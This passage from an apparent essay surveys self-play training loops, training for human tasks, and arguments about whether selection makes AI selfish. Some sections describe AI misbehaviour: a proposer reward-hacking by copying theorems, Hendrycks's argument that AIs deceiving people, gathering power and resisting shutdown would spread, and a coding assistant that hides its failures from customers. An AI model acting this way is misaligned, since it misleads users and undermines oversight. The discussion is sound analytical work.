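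The loop can also fail because of the solver. When Bailey and colleagues replaced their training rule for the solver with CISPO, another reinforcement-learning method, the solver's answers to a given problem became nearly identical. It then solved most problems either every time or never, which left the proposer with hardly any reward to learn from, and their method lost its advantage over reinforcement learning.

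### Keeping faulty problems out

Before a proposer's reward affects anything, the system has to decide which problems the solver will train on. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that this decision, which they call a gate, matters more than the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs. Their strict gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

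The proposer's reward was always the purely adversarial 1 − s, although in some runs the proposer's own claimed answer replaced the interpreter's output in calculating it. The solver earned its reward either for correct answers or for agreement among its attempts. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every valid program gives exactly one whole number. The table shows the final accuracy:

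| Gate | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Correct answers | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Correct answers | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

A solver rewarded for agreement can succeed by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Without the gate, solvers did this in both languages. The Python runs also failed when the solver was rewarded for correct answers, because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output could change from one run to the next. The small language has no such programs, so a solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its starting level there.

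Letting a small share of faulty programs through the gate did damage that barely showed in test accuracy. When the gate admitted 5 per cent of faulty programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate admitted 20 per cent, but it was 0.004 at 40 per cent.

These experiments also show that an adversarial reward can work. Every program that passes the gate has a definite answer, so the proposer can't win by setting an impossible problem. But a well-formed Lean statement may be false, so Bailey and colleagues needed a rule that gives no reward when every attempt fails.

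The gate prevented collapse, but it didn't sustain learning. The solver improved quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly until about step 440 as it reused old ones, and then stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool. Admitting faulty programs didn't help, even when Pu and colleagues waited until the model had stabilised. They suggest occasionally adding outside problems. A gate can also admit problems that are valid but of little use for training. Lean could check every proof of the long "or" theorems from Bailey and colleagues' proposer, but the solver learned little from them.

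### Rewarding what helps the solver

A proposer can also be rewarded for how much its problems improve the solver. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning can learn almost nothing from such problems because there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

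In their method, SOAR, the proposer writes sets of 64 problems with answers. A copy of the solver trains on each set for ten steps and then takes a test of 64 hard problems. The reward for the set is

R = accuracy after training − accuracy before training,

averaged over several copies to reduce noise. If a copy solves two of the 64 problems before training and five afterwards, it contributes 3/64, or about 0.047. The system then discards the trained copies, unless the proposer's recent average reward exceeds 0.01, in which case an improved copy becomes the new starting point. The proposer never sees the hard problems and learns about them only through this reward.

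Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh solvers on the best of these problems together with the hard ones. These solvers solved 18.9 per cent of unseen hard problems from the MATH benchmark at least once in 32 attempts. Solvers trained on the hard problems alone solved 9.6 per cent, and allowing four times as many attempts per problem during that training added only 2.8 points. On another benchmark, HARP, including the best of the generated problems in training raised the score by 4.2 points.

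They also trained proposers with the same procedure but with a reward for moderate difficulty. These did worse on average, and one of the three led to little or no progress on any benchmark. Their problems were far less varied. On a measure that estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set, their problems scored 10.8, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model's problems and 32.0 to 34.7 for those from proposers rewarded for improvement.

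Only about a third of SOAR's most useful problems came with a fully correct solution, and 63 per cent were well posed. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Pu and colleagues saw when faulty problems got in. The results may differ because SOAR tests every set against real problems and uses only a few hundred generated problems in total, so errors have less opportunity to build up.

Problems from the untrained model sometimes worked just as well, so the model had some teaching ability before training. With training, the proposer produced good sets more reliably, but it didn't get better at solving the hard problems itself. A model can apparently set useful exercises for problems it can't solve.

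The disadvantage of SOAR is that it has to train many solvers to calculate one round of rewards. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces that with an estimate. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed problem, and g_ref its gradient on a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed problem reduces the reference loss by approximately η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where the brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients. CompassPlay uses only their directions:

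reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

This is 1 when both problems would change the weights in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. For example, if a model has only two weights and g_ref is (1, 0), a problem with gradient (3, 4) gets 3/5 = 0.6, and a problem with gradient (0, 2) gets 0. Absolute Zero would give both problems the same reward if the solver got each of them right half of the time.

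The researchers compared this reward with Absolute Zero's on a 7-billion-parameter code model. The reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The table gives average scores in per cent:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| No reward for proposing | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

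Most of the improvement came without any reward for the proposer. Absolute Zero's reward added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics, though the version without a proposer reward had only one run, while the others had three. The proposer in that version could still change, because it shared its weights with the solver. The paper also reports that CompassPlay beat SOAR with less compute. But the comparison used the paper's own reconstruction of SOAR, which finished below the untrained model in both subjects, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

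A proposer can also game a reward for helping the solver. In a Lean experiment on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. The easiest way to match the gradient was to copy the theorem, and after 75 rounds, 96 per cent of the eligible proposals were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed cut that share to below 0.5 per cent. The corrected version needed 40 per cent less computing time to solve as many targets as a difficulty reward had solved in 150 rounds. By round 150, it led by only 21 targets, 2,031 to 2,010. These figures come from one run of each method.

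### Opposition or well-chosen problems

These rewards put the proposer and solver in conflict to different degrees. With 1 − s, the proposer's reward falls whenever the solver succeeds more often. With R-Zero's reward, if the most common answer is correct, the proposer's reward rises when the solver's success rate on a problem goes from 0.2 to 0.4, but falls when it goes from 0.6 to 0.8. SOAR rewards the proposer only if the solver gets better at the hard problems, so their rewards largely align.

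The more cooperative rewards did better than the less cooperative ones in the comparisons by Sundaram and colleagues and in CompassPlay, which suggests that opposition was not the source of the gains. As further evidence, Bailey and colleagues' proposer that saw no targets learned to write theorems that were difficult for the solver but didn't help it with the targets. Pu and colleagues show that a proposer can oppose the solver and still provide useful training, but they didn't test an untrained or cooperative proposer, so their results don't show that opposition caused the improvement from 0.14 to 0.71.

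The evidence therefore favours well-chosen problems over rivalry. A well-chosen problem has to be suitably difficult, valid, and relevant to something the solver can't yet do. So far the comparisons cover only mathematics and programming, mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the most cooperative reward has run for at most 200 rounds of proposer training. A direct test would run 1 − s and measured improvement in the same loop, with the same gate and computing budget, until both stalled.

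### What still comes from outside

Some of these systems use "zero data", which means that nobody supplies problems for this stage of training. The models have still learned from vast amounts of human writing, and most of the systems get further help:

| System | How it checks answers | What else people or other models supply |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | Three types of problem |
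| R-Zero | Agreement among the solver's answers | Instructions to write mathematics problems; limits on difficulty |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean | 3,323 targets; scoring instructions for the guide; 2,048 examples of guide scores from another model |
| *Survive or Collapse* | Python interpreter or agreement | A gate; 32 starting problems |
| SOAR | No check on the proposer's answers | Hard problems with known answers |
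| CompassPlay, coding version | Python interpreter | 32 mathematics problems with solutions |

The guide in Self-Guided Self-Play relied on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the theorems it produced, and rewrote the guide's instructions so that it would give lower scores to theorems with the faults they found. The guide doesn't learn, but they expect it would have to for the hardest problems, because what makes a useful exercise will change as the solver improves.

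R-Zero uses the least outside information of these systems, and its training signal deteriorated within a few rounds. An interpreter or a proof checker can keep the answers correct for longer, but it can't determine which true statements are worth proving. Self-Guided Self-Play, SOAR and CompassPlay get that information from problems that people had already chosen.

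## Training models to serve people's tasks

The companies that build the strongest AI systems also start from problems people chose, but on a far larger scale. Their models learn to predict text people wrote, then to give answers people prefer, and then to complete tasks whose results a program can check. The last two are service objectives. Predicting text isn't one, since hardly anybody wants it for its own sake, but it gives a model knowledge it uses in the later stages.

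### The stages of training

Most laboratories keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Foundations of machine learning* (Kasy, 2027) uses Olmo 3 to explain a sequence of training stages that most current models share.

Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and papers. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is −log πθ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the token that actually comes next. The loss is 1.39 (in natural logarithms) if the model gave that token a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if it gave it one half. Every published sentence therefore works as a series of small test questions with the answers attached. Some require only spelling, but predicting the last line of a proof can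 require following the proof. Two shorter stages then apply the same loss to 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and reasoning, and to 50 billion tokens of long documents.

Next come demonstrations, which are prompts with good responses by people or stronger models. The loss is still the same, but it counts only the tokens of the response. After that, evaluators compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely without letting the model drift too far from where it started. One way to write this goal is to maximise

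E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(πθ ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, D_KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model π_ref, and β sets the price of moving.

In the last stage, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with tests. R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, went straight from pretraining to this stage, with no demonstrations. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that training now covers about a million environments (settings in which a model can act and get a reward), and that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing than pretraining. A model called Beam had under four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 chips, then four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips, attempting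 tasks more than 100 million times in that second stage.

| Stage | Problem source | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text that people wrote | Updates that make the actual next token more probable |
| Demonstrations | Prompts with good responses | The same, for the response only |
| Preferences | Prompts with pairs of responses | Updates towards what evaluators prefer |
| Checkable tasks | Exercises, software problems and other environments | Updates towards attempts that pass the check |

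None of these stages has a second learner that benefits when the model fails. There is also no survival pressure, because the model learns by gradient descent throughout.

Training can compare a model's responses with one another without making learners compete. GRPO, the method used to train R1-Zero, has the model make several attempts at a problem and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward. An attempt therefore gets a higher adjusted reward if the others fail, but all the attempts come from the same weights. The subtraction doesn't change the direction of the average update, because the other attempts' rewards are independent of what this attempt contained and so cancel out on average. With G attempts, it multiplies the average update by (1 − 1/G), so with eight attempts the update is seven eighths as large as it would be with the raw rewards. Kasy describes such baselines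 as a way to reduce the variance of the estimate. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes how much each problem counts but doesn't set one learner against another.

Preference training is similar. Evaluators could score each response out of ten instead of comparing two, but most people find comparison easier. DeepSeek's full training process for R1 also discarded poor responses and trained on the good ones, which eliminated text but not the model that produced it.

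### How far this route has gone

OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score across companies on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. This shift may explain the faster rise, although computing budgets were also growing.

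The most striking result so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

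A person posed this problem, and the program that checked the answer did not benefit from rejecting a step. The model had no published proof to imitate, so finding one took more than repeating human text. However, Alpöge worked with Claude throughout, and Williams notes that the intelligence needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

Machine learning research is a messier test, because a proof checker can't verify an experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining, the model describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it on one chip and reports the result, and the model plans the next. Each attempt at a task can use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human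 attempt at each task was the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the best expert reached in 40, its "compute multiplier" is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months, and this rate did not increase. Models have thus become much quicker at reaching a good result, while the quality of the results has improved at a steadier rate.

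Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, 72 per cent of which combined known methods. The test therefore gives no evidence that people are more inventive than the models in 40 hours of experiments, which may be too little time for invention.

Jaffe and Sherburn list among the limitations that laboratories may not have trained for this skill directly, and that it may have improved as a by-product of general ability. This matters for open-ended growth because, if so, training on one set of tasks can produce skill at others, and people don't have to anticipate every skill they will want.

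These results fall well short of research without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on a different test that it cannot. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report that Claude leads 26 per cent of model research and development at Anthropic. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

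### What laboratories keep to themselves

Laboratories disclose only part of how they train their models, so outsiders don't fully know what role self-play has. A company could train a model against its own copies in games or debates, or on problems that other models write, without telling anyone.

Laboratories rarely share even basic measurements such as pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's pretraining loss in response to OpenAI's. The evaluation organisation METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster.

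The open recipes for Olmo 3 and R1 use no opponent. Both models learned from text, preferences and checkable tasks, but neither proved the Riemann hypothesis. So the models that best show training can work without rivals are not the ones that best show how far training can go. A laboratory could fill this gap in the evidence by training a frontier model twice, with and without self-play, and publishing the difference. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that frontier models owe most of their ability to text and checkable tasks, since the open models show that these work, but self-play may have added something important.

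### Development as a growing set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019, in a report called *Reframing Superintelligence*, that AI development is better understood as the growth of services than as the growth of a single mind. A service does a bounded job for someone, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Drexler's account of how such services could keep improving runs roughly as follows:

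1. People want something done, and developers build a service that does it.
2. Using the service reveals its faults and suggests other things that people might want.
3. Developing services is itself a set of tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and testing results, so developers build AI services for those too.
4. Each new service can become a tool for building the next ones.

AI technology as a whole would then improve itself, although no single system would have to rewrite itself or have any interest in surviving. The problems come from what people want, and services are selected by whether they do the job. Drexler allows for competition, since developers can have one system look for faults in another's design, but they would choose it for a purpose and could do without it elsewhere.

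A common objection is that one general agent would outperform many narrow services, because it could apply what it learned in one job to the next. The objectors have done better than Drexler on this point, since people now use the same few general models for law, programming and cooking. But the way laboratories build these models partly fits Drexler's account of separate services. Lambert describes a method in which developers first train a specialist model for each subject, then train a single student model to match all of them. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are among the models built this way.

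The merger matters less for open-ended growth than for safety, because a general model can get problems to solve from human demand just as a narrow one can. For growth, the relevant part of Drexler's account is the loop in which AI helps develop more AI. The research Claude does at Anthropic is an early example. People still choose what the loop should produce, and Drexler's account doesn't show that the loop would keep running well if they stopped.

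### Making help the goal

Ordinary training produces helpfulness through many separate tasks and scores. Some researchers instead make the person part of the objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced one such approach, the assistance game, in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The assistant has to infer this from what the person does.

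Suppose an assistant thinks someone wants tea with probability p and coffee with probability 1 − p. The right drink is worth 1 to both of them, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking first reduces the value by 0.1. On average, making tea immediately is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, making coffee immediately is worth 1 − 2p, and asking first is worth 0.9. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between 0.05 and 0.95. It needs no separate reward for asking, because asking leads to better help.

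This was hard to scale up because an assistant has to plan while uncertain about an enormous number of possible goals. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues made progress in 2025 with AssistanceZero, using the building game Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular structure, and the assistant can also place and remove blocks but doesn't know which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person has in mind. AssistanceZero combines AlphaZero's search procedure with predictions of what the person will do next and what they are trying to build. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without search, and it significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed.

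A later DeepMind program, MuZero, had already used this kind of search without an opponent, in single-player video games. AssistanceZero shows that the search is also useful when there is another player to help. But an assistance game is a common-payoff game, and all such games limit how much players can improve if the game stays fixed. Once the assistant builds every kind of house as well as possible, it can improve further only if a person has new ideas about what to build.

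Empowerment objectives try to avoid guessing the goal at all. They reward the assistant for increasing how much the person can affect what happens. The usual measure is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where I is the mutual information between the person's actions A and the resulting situation S′. When each action leads with certainty to one outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can bring about. Someone in a room with four reachable places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and an assistant that unlocks a door to four more raises this to 3.

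In 2025 Evan Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming assistants. Their assistant completes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. The study was small, and the help it tested was modest. People also don't always need more options, and an assistant that only kept options open might never finish a job. Still, unlike most service objectives, empowerment doesn't require a list of tasks, and there is no obvious limit to how much people could be able to do.

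### Competition stored in the text

Much of human text is a product of competition. Scientists raced one another to discoveries, lawyers wrote arguments to defeat other arguments, and natural selection shaped the brains of everyone who wrote. A model trained on this text might get its ability from past competition.

The historical point is correct, so no language model is an example of intelligence arising from a world without competition. But that doesn't mean the training run itself needs competition. A student can learn calculus from a textbook without repeating Newton and Leibniz's quarrel over who invented it. The training text also came from cooperation and patient solitary work, and no experiment has measured how much each contributes. Researchers could partly answer this by replacing the debates, game records and other adversarial writing in a training set with an equal amount of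 other text, then comparing the resulting models.

Stored competition doesn't set an obvious limit on what models can eventually learn. A stronger version of the objection holds that it does, because the supply is finite and growth will stop when models have absorbed it. This would be convincing if models only imitated, but the last stage of training rewards whatever passes the check, even if no person ever wrote it. The Riemann proof is one example of where that can lead. Stored competition explains how such training gets started, since a model that knew nothing would almost never solve a hard problem.

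### Rivalry between companies

Selection acts between versions of a model even if it doesn't act within a training run, because the companies that pay for training compete with each other. They compare their models on the same benchmarks, customers switch to better models, and companies retire models that fall behind.

This selection is real, but it conveys very little information. Choosing the best of n models provides at most log₂ n bits, so if customers picked one winner from 200 models in a year, their choice would supply fewer than 8 bits. A pass-or-fail check can provide up to 1 bit per attempt, or up to 100 million bits over Beam's 100 million attempts. The useful amount is much smaller, because many attempts provide the same information. Even so, customers' choices supply too little information to have taught a model to write a proof.

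A few bits can have large consequences, though, if they determine which training method everyone uses next. Rivalry also attracts money and makes companies hurry. Huamani and Ortutay report that in September 2026 several leaders of AI companies joined a call to slow the technology down. A company that could slow down alone without losing anything would have less need for such a call. Rivalry may also determine where companies direct their effort. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that if laboratories agreed to limit pretraining, they would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

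Competition in mathematics has been quite open. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most prestigious in the field. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a rival proof, announced a stronger result. The competition may well have sped up both solutions, but the problem was there to solve regardless.

Rivalry also hinders capability growth. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because that evidence could have helped other laboratories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated to publish the company's loss figures because they show competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Laboratories that hide results from one another must sometimes repeat each other's experiments.

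Competition between companies has probably made capability grow faster, but that doesn't show that growth requires competition. A government or charity with the same chips, staff and data could run the same training, and the non-profit Allen Institute already does so on a smaller scale. The institute uses ideas that commercial laboratories developed, however, so it isn't a clean test of growth without competition. It is also unclear whether anyone would spend as much without competitors. Selection between versions may also influence models' goals, but that is a separate question from whether their ability depends on it.

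### Whether tasks and checks will run out

People have written a limited amount of text and will write only a limited number of exercises for machines. If training models to serve people's tasks depends on that text and those exercises, it could stall like any other system with a fixed set of problems.

Text prediction, at least, shows no sign of stalling. OpenAI published the log-perplexity (average loss per token) of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) concludes that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. However, the sample contains only code, so the trend might be different for ordinary prose.

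The supply of tasks depends on people who build environments. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 2,000 publications, argues that increasingly complex environments have driven progress in reinforcement learning as much as better methods have. The survey can show that environments became more complex as agents improved, but better agents also give researchers a reason to build harder environments. Luo and colleagues also point out that one environment can hold any number of tasks, because changing the reward changes the task. In a maze, an agent can look for the exit, patrol the corridors or avoid traps. A software project can supply requests to fix a fault, add a feature or make the program faster. But such variations can go on forever without getting harder, as with the randomly generated kitchens in Jha and colleagues' experiments.

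Human demand is a better candidate for a source of problems that keeps growing. People who once asked a model to correct a few lines of code now ask for a whole program, and they will presumably ask for more when that becomes cheap. In science, too, answers lead to new questions. Hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and mathematicians can now build on those results. They also have a 17-million-line proof to understand, which they hope contains ideas that apply elsewhere. None of these problems comes from a rival, and they have no known end.

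However, people's demand for help doesn't automatically produce useful training. Most requests resemble earlier ones, so a model learns little from them. The answers to difficult requests also tend to be the hardest to check. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, give the example of AI safety research, where many questions concern future systems or whether a model is being deceptive, and no program can grade the answers. They had experienced researchers score research proposals from 1 to 5, inferred from the scores which of two proposals the researchers preferred, and kept 92 pairs with fairly clear preferences. They estimate that human researchers agree with these preferences 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

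Choosing a research question seems to be harder for models than answering it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. For now, people are needed to supply problems as well as approval, and their time is limited.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured what happens when models lack a reliable check. On four of their tasks, they hid the scoring rule and told the models only that a score existed. Both models lost about half of their efficiency. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, though with so few tasks the drops are not statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble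 the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Better models may therefore be able to supply some of the missing checks themselves.

Experiments can also provide feedback that doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the proposal, since a drug either helps patients or doesn't. But a clinical trial takes years, while Lean can check a short proof in seconds. Capability growth from training on people's tasks will therefore probably be uneven, fast in mathematics and programming and slower where results take years to judge or people disagree about what is good. Making models compete would not remove this difficulty. Self-play worked in chess because the rules determine who has won. If two models debated which research to pursue, somebody would still have to decide which was right.

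## What each kind of pressure does to a system's goals

Two training methods can produce equally capable systems with different goals. A "goal" here is an outcome that a system reliably brings about in many situations, whether or not it wants anything as a person does.

### Selection for survival

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential AI systems are likely to become selfish even if nobody designs them that way. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, and a system can do this without bad intentions. When a male lion kills another male's cubs, their mother is ready to mate sooner, so males that do this leave more offspring without planning to spread their genes.

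The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ in their goals, knowledge and planning ability.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate what already exists.
3. Some systems spread more than others. Together with the first two points, this meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
4. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI outperform those that don't, so people gradually give up control.
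5. Systems with weaker restrictions have more options. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told never to break it can do, and more.
6. Over many generations, systems that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off become more common.

One careful developer can't prevent this, because other developers' less scrupulous systems would spread faster.

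Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes under selection. If copies resemble their originals exactly, the change is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z measures the trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a population is selfish (z = 1) and half is helpful (z = 0). If each selfish system leaves three copies and each helpful one leaves two, the selfish share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If people then delete half of the selfish copies, it falls to 43 per cent instead. Selection therefore increases selfishness only where selfish variants leave more copies, and the equation leaves open whether they do.

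The evolved programs described earlier support part of Hendrycks's argument. Every lineage that lasted in the Z80 soups maintained itself, and Tierra's parasites lived off other programs' work. But stealing became rare in some worlds where programs still had to copy themselves to survive. Survival selection reliably produces self-maintenance. Its effect on how a system treats others depends on how much the system loses by treating them badly.

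### Breeding for usefulness

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but their breeders wanted meek and obedient animals and kept aggressive ones from reproducing, so selection made many breeds less selfish. On this view, the effect of selection depends on who controls reproduction. At present people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and they try to remove systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

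Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more copies, including selective breeding. The evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mainly from wild organisms, where nobody chooses which ones reproduce. AI development also differs from wild evolution in that engineers plan many of the changes they make, and companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix.

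This shows that selfishness doesn't follow from the three conditions alone. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that bred systems may still be unsafe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could breed AI weapons. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", that is, copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money.

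In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that this might not be far off. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry's answer, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, goes through their objections to the comparison with domestic animals:

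- Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different aims also bred crops, and that this is still not blind selection.
- Companies may select for docility, but later users may select for addictive or aggressive behaviour. Boudry accepts this, but attributes the harm to those users' intentions.
- Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control.

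The chess example is weak evidence about agents that can run code and send messages, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Boudry has a stronger argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues present as a step towards an ecosystem, because people still choose the benchmarks it uses to select agents. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. This principle is a reason to prevent AI systems from going feral, but it isn't evidence that they are about to.

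Breeders can select only for what they observe, which is a harder problem for the domestication reply. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by merely appearing useful. Boudry and Friederich object that a system which hides selfish aims must already have some, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. But a system can mislead people without any selfish aim. Suppose one coding assistant reports its failures and another, just as capable, writes code that hides them. Customers who can't see the hidden failures will prefer the second assistant, and its developer will build on it. Breeding can therefore make systems deceptive even when every breeder wants honest ones.

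In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that language models are selfish. He traces values to living things' need to keep rebuilding themselves. Evolution gave organisms internal signals that stand in for selection, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. Language models produce text for other people and take their goals from prompts, so he concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. This fits how training works, since a network's weights persist whatever the network does. But he also says that models absorb human values from human text. That text is full of people who cling to life and fight over resources, so a model could learn to act like them without ever having to survive.

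### When helping people pays

Domestication lasts only as long as helpful systems leave more copies than unhelpful ones. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when helpful systems would do so. The individuals in the model are AI instances, each representing a fixed amount of computing power. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage, and a share f of each lineage's instances help people. Helping takes up a fraction c of the resources an instance could otherwise use to make more instances.

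If helping made people richer and they supported all AI equally, helpful lineages would pay the cost while their rivals shared the benefit. Selection would then eliminate helpfulness. In the model, people can prevent this by favouring helpful instances when something goes wrong. With probability p in each generation, a shock such as a hardware failure hits a whole lineage at once, and people restore some of its instances. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their support. A lineage may also be able to restore itself. If h_A is its own capacity to do so and h_H is the human capacity, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is

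f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one.

The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is what that insurance loses because people mistakenly restore instances that didn't help. The third is what it loses because the lineage can recover alone. Suppose shocks come in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent of an instance's resources. The formula then gives these shares:

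| Accuracy of human support | Lineage can't restore itself | Lineage has a tenth of the human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours helping only when accuracy is above about 86 per cent. That threshold rises to about 93 per cent if the lineage has a tenth of the human capacity to restore it. Even with perfect accuracy, only a fifth of the instances are helpful, because shocks are rare and helping lowers the helper's own fitness.

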